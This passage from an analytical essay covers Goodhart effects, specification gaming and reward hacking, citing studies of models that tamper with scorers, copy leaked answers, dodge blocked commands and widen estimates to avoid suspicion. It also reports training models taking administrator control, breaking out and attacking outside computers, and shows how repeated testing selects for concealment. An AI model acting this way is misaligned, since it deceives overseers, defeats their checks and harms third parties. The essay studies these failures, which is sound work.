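The hopeful result requires the error to be independent of the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normally distributed, and only candidates with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with a variance of 4. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these middling candidates, because error can raise only their scores. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value tends to 0 as selection gets harder, but it tends to 1, because a higher true value still helps within this group. Either way, the winner is mediocre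 however hard the selection, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every true value.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study a common way of training language models, in which developers reward a model according to the scores of a reward model and penalize it for drifting from its original behaviour. If the errors in those scores have heavy tails, the penalty may not help. The language model can behave almost exactly as before but, on rare occasions, give an answer that the reward model hugely overrates. Its average reward can then be as high as we like, with almost no penalty and no gain in usefulness. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, and the most overrated text they found by deliberate search did not score highly enough to outweigh the penalty for producing it.

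### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without random error because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about *L* features of the world and a machine whose objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up limited resources. Each feature also has a minimum value.

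Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one of these features were higher, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the original state could not have been the maximum.

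Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility, or overall value, is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

For example, if every floor is zero, revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, the total is 17.6. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four features are at 5. Further shifts still raise the proxy but lower the total. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and the total is 14.1.

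This machine comes close to Wiener's fifth mark, the search for our mistakes, because any feature the designer forgets ends up at its minimum. But diversity doesn't appear in the machine's objective, and it falls only because it uses resources that could raise the proxy.

The second theorem concerns unlimited losses, and its key condition is *compactness*. This means that for every level *u*, the set of states that are feasible, ignoring the floors, and at least as good as *u* is closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level *u*, maximizing the proxy eventually drives true utility down to *u* or lower, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough floor.

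The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may not be that low. In his example, the two features are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below zero, the limit on resources is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and true utility is *x* + *y*. Maximizing happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

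The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every feasible state is at least as good as *u* when *u* is low enough, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once we ignore the floors. But maximizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some unmentioned feature is above its floor. If this holds, maximizing the proxy never gives the best result. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than we are now.

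These conditions are easier to believe than compactness, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If losing all diversity would be worse than the present, whatever we gained in exchange, then the first theorem is enough to show that maximizing the proxy is a bad idea. That seems acceptable, because it replaces a question about the geometry of utility functions with one that a designer can actually consider, which is how bad it would be to have none of something the proxy leaves out. Neth also notes that the theorems concern the long run and do not establish how soon the harm begins.

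### Whether severe failure is the default

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong failure, in which further optimization lowers performance on the true goal, is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. They reason that human wishes are too vague and context-dependent to specify fully, so a proxy will leave many dimensions unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them. Strong failure can be avoided, in their view, only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely.

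They rely on the two mathematical papers by El-Mhamdi and his coauthors, whose results are more mixed than the claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the expected goal rises and then drops sharply as selection gets stronger, if the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the independent error follows a power law, like the error in the table of good and bad candidates. But it drops only to its level without selection, so an overseer who selects too hard wastes effort and loses the gains of milder selection, but does no worse than by choosing at random.

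In such cases, the useful amount of selection can be surprisingly small. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that if the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. When the goal also has a heavy tail, the trouble may start only under much stricter selection. In one of their examples, it started when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

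Selection can do unlimited harm, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang get this result only by letting the error depend on the goal. In their construction the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, so the most extreme scores come from terrible candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi find a case in which the expected goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. The harm therefore depends on both the thickness of the tail and which candidates have the large errors.

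In experiments, Gao and colleagues also found that optimizing too hard against a reward model makes true performance decline, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors aren't independent of an answer's true quality, since whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as heavier tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

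Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. This is a good reason for caution, but it weakens the claim that strong failure is the "default", because it means nobody can know that the tail is the bad kind. The evidence supports the more modest claim that strong failure is a real possibility, even when proxy and goal correlate well among ordinary candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far a user's tastes will drift toward whatever the system shows. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, and the version that the proxy ranked first scored 986.

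A newer argument for pessimism is based on capability rather than tails. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider fixed objectives that judge only outcomes. A robot that acts at random will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. If competent pursuit of an arbitrary objective is that much worse than random action, then under their conditions a capable enough machine causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. The danger comes from competence, since they also show that a machine whose capability is limited to the right degree does valuable work with the same objective.

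This result applies to a machine that finds the best possible policy for its actual environment. Evolution and training usually find something that is only better than the nearby alternatives, so they might never reach the catastrophic optimum. Counting on that would be unwise as training gets more powerful.

### Spiders, brains and laboratories

Similar failures occur well outside AI. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) propose that these failures share a mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. Whenever a system selects on an imperfect proxy or rewards people according to one, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They apply the idea to neuroscience, economics and ecology, and stress that the failure is often only partial.

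In ecology, a female animal may choose a mate by a visible sign of his quality. Males of one spider species court females with gifts of food, some of which are worthless. In the brain, dopamine helps to mark which actions are worth repeating, and addictive drugs raise it without benefiting the body. In economics, the proxies include test scores and performance targets.

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories give a reason to doubt that one mechanism explains every Goodhart effect. In the batch of a thousand normal candidates, no pressure acts on the proxy. Selection does not change the proxy's accuracy for any candidate, but the winner is still worse than its score suggests.

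Inheritance removes much of this difficulty. Suppose the winner of the thousand produces the next batch of a thousand. Each offspring inherits the winner's true value and error, with a new standard normal change added separately to each. Every round then adds about 2.3 to the leader's true value and 2.3 to its error. After ten rounds its error is about 23, whereas the largest error in the original batch was probably a little over 3. If the true value also has a ceiling of 7, the leader reaches it in about three rounds, and after that nearly all the improvement in its score is error. The account of John and colleagues therefore fits repeated selection with inheritance much better than it fits a single choice from a fixed list.

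Science may be an example of a Goodhart effect. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, notes that journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but this information doesn't exist yet. Hiring committees then judge researchers by their publications. Braganza argues that in any competitive social system, the proxy used to judge competitors becomes their target.

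Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true and that every laboratory detects 80% of the true ones. A careful laboratory mistakes 5% of the false ones for true, so if it tests 100 hypotheses, it gets 8 real findings and 4.5 spurious ones on average. A careless laboratory that mistakes 40% of the false ones for true also gets 8 real findings, but 36 spurious ones. The careless laboratory probably works faster, and even from the same number of hypotheses it has more than three times as much to publish, although 82% of its findings are wrong, compared with 36% for the careful laboratory.

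In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a community of this sort in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. Laboratories that published more had their methods copied more often. Over time the methods got worse and the share of false findings rose. Replication studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it. No one in the simulation cheated or had a strategy. A researcher in such a community could sincerely follow a successful teacher's methods and never learn that they had spread because they produce false positives.

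### A passive flaw and a crowd around it

In all of these cases except the adversarial kind, the flaw in the measure is Augustinian. Journals can't foresee replications, and the site's proxy omits diversity, whether or not anyone exploits these flaws. Like the combination lock, the flaws don't change while we look for them. But selection favors candidates that the measure overrates because of its flaw, so the overseer faces more of them than it would without selection.

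Wiener's case for naivety rested on *p*, the chance that a trick is coming. Among the thousand normal candidates, the closest equivalent to a trick is an error large enough to mislead, say one above 2. An overseer who checks candidates at random will find such an error in about one of every forty-four, and may reasonably conclude that precautions aren't worth taking. But the winner has an error above 2 about two times in three. Nobody has hidden anything from the overseer, and the record of ordinary candidates is accurate, but the overseer can't rely on it to judge a candidate that won by its score.

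## Specification gaming and what happens after each patch

An overseer who finds a flaw in a measure usually tries to repair it by changing the score or banning whatever exploited the flaw. Selection then starts again under the new rules. Sometimes the repair works, but sometimes the next winner exploits another flaw close to the old one, and the overseer seems to be facing Wiener's third mark, a policy that changes when we begin to discover it.

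*Specification gaming* means meeting the letter of a stated objective in a way its author did not want. The easiest cases to think about come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies and varies candidate designs and keeps those with the highest scores. The candidates have no knowledge of the experimenter, so any gaming is unplanned.

### Falling towers and empty lists

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snakelike wriggle. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them adding a somersault to go further. To fix this, Sims let each creature settle before he started to reward movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this and 31 other stories from researchers.

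Peter Krčah had trouble evolving creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced a tall tower that stood still. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started out lowest, so standing still earned nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as well. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, these creatures kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

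Being tall raised both scores. The second score would have favoured the somersault even if Krčah had never tried the first, so nothing in the process had to detect that he had ruled out towers.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. For one faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. When experimenters limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

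In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. The test then had nothing to compare outputs against, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its rivals. We would call this sabotage if a human programmer did it, but selection didn't favour the deletion, because it gave the candidate no advantage over its rivals.

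### The next best thing

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the general pattern in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* with an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin, and then to an advertising campaign for heroin.

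In Yudkowsky's notation, each round goes as follows:

1. The AI's preferences in round *i* are a utility function *U*ᵢ, which gives every outcome a score.
2. The best option it can find under *U*ᵢ is *X*ᵢ, which the programmers do not want.
3. They write a penalty *P*ᵢ meant to exclude *X*ᵢ and anything as bad. Adding it gives new preferences, *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ, where *P*ᵢ is a large negative number for whatever the ban covers and zero for everything else.
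4. The AI settles on an option that seems acceptable.
5. More options come within its reach. The best one under *U*ᵢ₊₁ is now *X*ᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles *X*ᵢ but lies just outside the ban, and the programmers have to write *P*ᵢ₊₁.

*X*ᵢ₊₁ is the *nearest unblocked strategy*. It tends to be near *X*ᵢ because the options most like *X*ᵢ often score well for the same reason *X*ᵢ did. Step 4 is the most dangerous because everything the programmers see suggests that their repair has worked.

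Yudkowsky describes an AI that plans, but his argument doesn't require planning. His first precondition is that the AI pursues goals or conducts "some other search" that, when blocked from one solution, may find a similar one that meets the same criterion. Krčah's evolving creatures and neural network training both satisfy this precondition.

Yudkowsky adds two more preconditions. The domain has to be too rich for us to list every solution similar to a banned one. Noughts and crosses fails this condition, because anyone can check all nine squares and see that none of the others can replace the centre. The AI also has to lack an exact definition of what we value. Chess is too rich for anyone to list the good moves, but a program can have an exact definition of checkmate, so programmers don't need to keep banning bad moves one by one. A very poor chess program might still need such bans. Yudkowsky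 suggests that if it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, forbidding that could well lead it to move the queen to the left edge.

### Counting the patches

Suppose a hospital wants to treat emergency patients sooner. It uses a search program to choose, from ten policies, the one under which the highest percentage of patients see a doctor within four hours of registration.

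| Policy | Score | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Register patients only when a doctor is free | 100 | No |
| Keep patients in the ambulance until a doctor is free | 97 | No |
| Have a doctor greet each patient, then send them back to wait | 95 | No |
| Turn minor cases away at the door | 92 | No |
| Call in two more doctors | 90 | Yes |
| Treat minor cases in a separate clinic | 86 | Yes |
| See the quickest cases first, however ill the others are | 84 | No |
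| Open another treatment room | 80 | Yes |
| Shorten the forms | 75 | Yes |
| Change nothing | 70 | Yes |

The program first picks late registration. If the hospital bans exactly that, the program picks the waiting ambulances. After further bans, it picks the greeting, then turning people away, and after the fourth ban, calling in two more doctors. Seeing the quickest cases first is also unwanted, but the hospital never needs to ban it because a wanted policy scores higher.

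Suppose the program now considers ten more policies. Five are unwanted and score 99, 98, 96, 94 and 91, and the other five score below 90. The policy that scores 99 hands out numbered tickets and registers patients when their number comes up. The one that scores 98 keeps patients in a tent beside the ambulances. The four existing bans don't cover any of the new policies, so the hospital needs five more, nine in all, before the program chooses the same two doctors again. If the new policies had also included a wanted one that scored 97, two more bans would have been enough.

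So the hospital has to ban only the unwanted policies that outscore the best wanted one. If the policies' scores fell in random order, each unwanted policy would have a 1 in (*G* + 1) chance of beating all *G* wanted ones, so the hospital would expect to ban *B* ÷ (*G* + 1) of the *B* unwanted policies. That is about 0.83 bans with five policies of each kind, and just under one with five hundred of each.

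More patching is needed when many of the highest-ranked options are unwanted, not simply when there are more options. There is good reason to expect unwanted options to rank highly, because Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter intended. For example, moving a hospital's registration desk costs much less than hiring doctors.

A broader ban can save effort. "No policy may delay registration" would cover the late registration, the ambulances, the tickets and the tent. But somebody has to notice what the four have in common, and the ban might also stop a doctor from treating a cardiac arrest before anyone has registered the patient.

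### Would anybody build such a thing?

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's article in a comment on it. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize some *X* while ruling out bad solutions with an improvised penalty *Y*, because such a design looks "totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to work on designs that might succeed, or that fail for subtler reasons. Christiano took the problem as an argument against giving an AI an explicit goal.

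Yudkowsky's best guess was that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced AIs will pursue consequences, or maximize anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would, and took Christiano to think they needn't, because an AI could instead choose the actions its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that such an AI would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design in enough detail.

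Christiano's prediction about what people would do now looks too hopeful. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training that rewards a model when its code passes the tests but cuts the reward to zero if a grader confirms that the model copied a leaked answer. This is more or less "maximize *X*, except for *Y*". Christiano could fairly reply that this is only one part of a larger training process and that nobody proposes to make an AI safe by this method alone.

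Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI could learn from many patches what they were for and extend them to cases nobody had mentioned. After patches banning late registration, waiting ambulances and empty greetings, the hospital's program might infer that patients should get treatment sooner. Armstrong was unsure whether this could work without the AI learning to manipulate the people who write the patches.

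In his article, Yudkowsky also objects that although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and a few labelled examples aren't enough to determine it. The same may be true of "low-value solution", even though people find the concept easy.

Xiaomi's developers tried something like Armstrong's idea. They took cases where their model had cheated and wrote training examples in which the model identifies its faulty reasoning, corrects it and continues the task properly. They report that these examples improved its alignment, but they don't say by how much. They also kept several other defences, so they evidently didn't expect the examples to cover everything.

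### When a patch ends the matter

In many of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, a patch eventually solved the problem. In one experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, and the animals with the winning neural networks ate every other object without identifying it. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order. Some of Sims's swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator calculated movement step by step with a simple method whose errors could build up in fast motion. After he fixed this and a similar bug, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. GenProg's users also eventually got working repairs by rewriting the score or prohibiting certain kinds of behaviour.

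William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The winning arrangement put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next winner broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the project. In another case, digital organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever they were in a test that killed fast reproducers, and the first fix only partly worked.

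The repairs that worked best removed something the exploit needed. An animal can't succeed by alternating its responses when the sequence is random, and a tower that has already fallen can't convert its height into speed. Punch's physicists also changed the model itself and not just a list of forbidden results, but the model had other errors that nobody knew about. We can't tell from these stories how often patches succeed, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, and a repair that works the first time is rarely surprising.

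### Rates in current models

People who work on language models usually call specification gaming *reward hacking*, though some reserve that name for exploits during training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked in 0.7% of runs on a broad collection of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on a second set of tasks, about AI research, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

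*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tests, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model must summarize several articles, but the file for one article is empty. The model knows that the grading program checks only that every answer is present and in the right format. Inventing a summary counts as gaming. In another, a customer service agent should give every customer a link for rating its work, and the test measures whether it leaves out the link more often for angry customers.

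Every model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, each made up of an earlier version and a later one trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later version gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in the coding tests (301%) than in the others (43%), as we would expect if models had learned the habit from the coding problems common in such training. But the researchers couldn't examine how the frontier models were trained, so they don't know how much of the habit comes from rewarded exploits and how much from a general style of reasoning.

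Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports reward-hacking rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, compares R1-Zero's rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero. The survey warns against combining rates from different tests into a single rate.

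Other results support this warning. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a benchmark of 21 games with deliberate loopholes, how often a model hacked in one setting did not predict how often it hacked in another. Rogero's overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. Its immediate predecessor was one of the two models that scored 0% in Thaman's tests. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, although their methods have become more sophisticated.

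### Closing a leak

Many coding tests use real bugs that programmers fixed years ago, so the answer is often on the internet or in the project's history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at one such test. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

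The score fell less than the amount of copying might suggest. If 63% of the successes were copied, they made up about 55 points of the original score, but closing the leaks lowered the score by only 14. Assuming that the restrictions affected nothing else, the model could solve about three-quarters of the copied problems by itself, and doing so was the best strategy left for those problems after the patch.

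Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, chose 20 tasks at the edge of what models can do, removed later versions of the code from the projects' histories and cut off the network, so there was no answer left to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and those that found nothing in the obvious places tried more unusual ones. Such attempts were rare on easy problems. Gui counted reading the ordinary history and recalling a fix from training as honest work, so the result doesn't depend on a broad definition of cheating.

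Gui believes the habit is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers did leak. If so, the selection happened during training. A model's settings don't change during a test, so when it tries one route after another within a single attempt, the model is doing the searching, not the process that trained it. Closing the leak stops the cheating from succeeding, but it doesn't change the habit unless training continues with the leak closed.

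Before training its model, Xiaomi's team had an AI agent search the training environments for exploits. The agent found many that the team's clean-up had missed. The team fixed these and ran the agent again, and it found more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. They then kept auditing the model during training, since it might discover exploits the agent hadn't. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run.

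This is the most encouraging of the recent results, and it shows that patching can work in a domain much more complex than noughts and crosses. But the figure counts only hacks that the team's grader confirmed, and "no exploit left" means only that this particular agent could find none. In Yudkowsky's terms, Xiaomi's developers reached step 4, and a more capable model might take them to step 5.

Rogero recounts that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, a website where programmers share code, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. In a more serious case, models in training at OpenAI spent over two months exploiting an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in July 2026. It revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses and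 continued training. Within days the models found a new way to send messages through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked other organizations' computers.

### Asking a model not to

An overseer can ask a language model not to cheat, an option that Krčah didn't have. METR tried four additions to the prompt on a task that o3 tended to hack, with 20 runs for each. With no addition, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs. The rate was also 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% with a request for methods that the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

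Newer models have responded better. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, and 20% with a prompt against hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model faced difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges and could attack outsiders unconnected to the task. It attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

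| Model | Instruction | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Do not cheat | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No internet access | 12% | 0.4% |

The three tests differ too much to compare across rows, but the effect within the last row is very large. Some of the improvement also appears without a specific ban. When it announced Astra, OpenAI said that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, and that Astra never did. However, Astra often considered whether the institute's challenges were simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

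Instructions like these work best when the overseer already knows the exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which exploit to avoid in each of their eight tests. Gaming fell to nearly zero in a test about logging invalid sales, but only slightly in the coding tests. They note that a real overseer couldn't write such precise bans without knowing every possible exploit. Giving models an alternative to gaming helped in some cases. When models were told to skip any data-entry task they couldn't complete, the rate of invented summaries fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model.

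An instruction can also be much weaker when selection keeps favouring behaviour that violates it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments on four small open models, in which training rewarded successful hacks while the prompt prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking, but all four models still learned to do it.

### Models that know the solution is unwanted

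Unlike Sims's towers, current language models can represent what the user wants, and some plainly recognize that their solution doesn't provide it. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its own hacking plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its hacks were what users wanted, so it wasn't simply answering "no" whenever it was asked.

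o3's answer afterwards shows that it could recognize the cheating, but not that this recognition influenced its choice. The program it wrote is better evidence of that. The task was to do a calculation as fast as possible, and the scorer had already computed the correct result for comparison. o3's program disabled a function that the scorer needed for accurate timing, then searched the computer's memory for the scorer's result and returned it. According to comments in the code, disabling the function skips the scorer's timing calls, and anywhere else the program should do the calculation properly. If those comments reflect how o3 arrived at the design, it chose the act for its foreseen effect on the scorer, which is what intent means here. Training made such behaviour likely without having any intent itself.

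A model's own account of its reasons can be misleading. According to Rogero, Thaman found explicit reasoning in favour of the exploit in 72% of hacking episodes, and this reasoning often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. One of the small models in the experiments with prohibitions could still identify the forbidden tricks as reward hacks after training, yet it described its own use of them as a way of *preventing* reward hacking, so its motives are harder to establish than its knowledge.

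Evidence from inside a model avoids some of this difficulty. METR examined AI agents at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article about the findings, describes an agent that had to give an estimate with a margin of error and accidentally saw the correct answer. It deliberately widened the margin so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". An analysis of the model's internal activity found that features associated with avoiding suspicion were active at the time.

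## How selection against detection produces concealment

The agent that widened its margin of error seems to have done so to avoid suspicion. Faults can also become hard to detect without anyone trying to hide them, if repeated testing removes the ones it detects and leaves the rest.

Suppose an overseer tests 100 faulty variants of something, such as germs, weeds or versions of a program. Of these, 99 are visible, meaning the test catches each of them 90% of the time. The other one is hidden, and the test catches it only 5% of the time. The overseer discards whatever the test catches, then tests the rest again.

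| Rounds completed | Visible variants left | Hidden variants left | Hidden share | Share the next round would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.95 | 9% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 48% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 90% | 14% |

The numbers are averages over many such batches, so they include fractions. After three rounds, about one variant is left per batch, and about 90% of the survivors across all batches are hidden. Each round multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible variants by 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or 9.5. Three rounds multiply it by 857, which turns 1 to 99 into almost 9 to 1.

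The overseer was right to use the filter, because it removed 99% of the fault. Without it there would still be a hundred faulty variants, including the hidden one. But a fourth round would catch only 14% of the remaining fault, even though no variant became harder to detect. *Selected concealment* is a trait that hides something from a test and has spread because the test removed the alternatives.

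### When the survivors multiply

One leftover fault may not matter much if it doesn't multiply. But suppose every variant that passes the test splits into two copies of itself before the next round. Each round, the visible variants shrink to a fifth of their previous number, while the hidden ones grow by a factor of 1.9.

| Test | Faulty variants tested | Of which hidden | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
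| 1 | 100 | 1 | 89 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 47 | 47 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 89 | 89 | 4.5 |

The number of alarms keeps falling until the fifth test, but the number of faulty variants stops falling after the third. An overseer who relied on the alarms would think the fault was smallest at the fifth test, when the number of faulty variants is already about three-quarters above its lowest point. By the eighth test there are nearly as many faulty variants as at the start, but a test that once raised 89 alarms now raises four or five. The overseer could still avoid this outcome by luck, because the hidden line dies out about one time in nineteen.

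This result depends on three conditions. First, the variants must differ in how visible they are. If all 100 had been visible, the fault would have died out unless a mutation produced a hidden variant. Second, hidden variants must have hidden offspring. Third, the overseer must keep using the same test. If the second and third rounds of the original filter had used different tests that each caught 90% of both visible and hidden variants, an average of about 0.1 variants would have survived, and the hidden share would have stayed at 9%.

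The biologist George Price published an equation in 1970 that captures the first two conditions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it also holds for the reinforcement learning of language models:

change in the average trait = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + average of (*ω* × Δ*s*)

Here *s* is how much of the trait a variant has, *ω* is the factor by which the variant's share of the population changes in one round, and Δ*s* is how much the trait changes as it is passed on. The covariance, Cov, is positive when variants with more of the trait gain share.

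In the filter, let *s* be 1 for a hidden variant and 0 for a visible one. The hidden variant's share grows by a factor of 8.76 in the first round, so the covariance is 0.01 × (8.76 − 1), or about 0.078, which is the rise from 1% to 8.8%. If all variants were equally visible, the covariance would be zero. If the offspring of hidden variants were no more likely than others to be hidden, the last term would be −0.078 and cancel the gain.

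In training, the variants are the different answers a model might give. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a suggested answer from a user. They rewarded only correct answers, so agreeing with the user earned nothing in itself. When at least half the suggestions were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When 10% or 25% were right, it didn't learn to follow wrong suggestions. The equation matched the measured changes to within about three percentage points.

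In a simpler simulation, Soubki and colleagues found that training can't spread a trait that appears in none of the possible answers, even if the trait would be associated with high reward. They present the equation as a way to explain past changes, not to forecast new ones. An overseer can't use it to find out in advance whether a hidden variant exists.

### Organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, once met all three conditions by accident while working with Avida, a program in which digital organisms evolve. According to Discover (2005), each organism is a string of commands that copies itself, occasionally with mutations. The experimenters feed the organisms numbers, and organisms that can do something useful with them, such as adding two together, reproduce faster.

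Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They might do well because they are robust, meaning that mutations do them little harm, or because they perform tasks and so reproduce faster. To study the effect of robustness alone, he tried to stop reproduction from speeding up. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, the system paused at every mutation and tested the mutant in a separate environment to see how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and put the rest back into the population.

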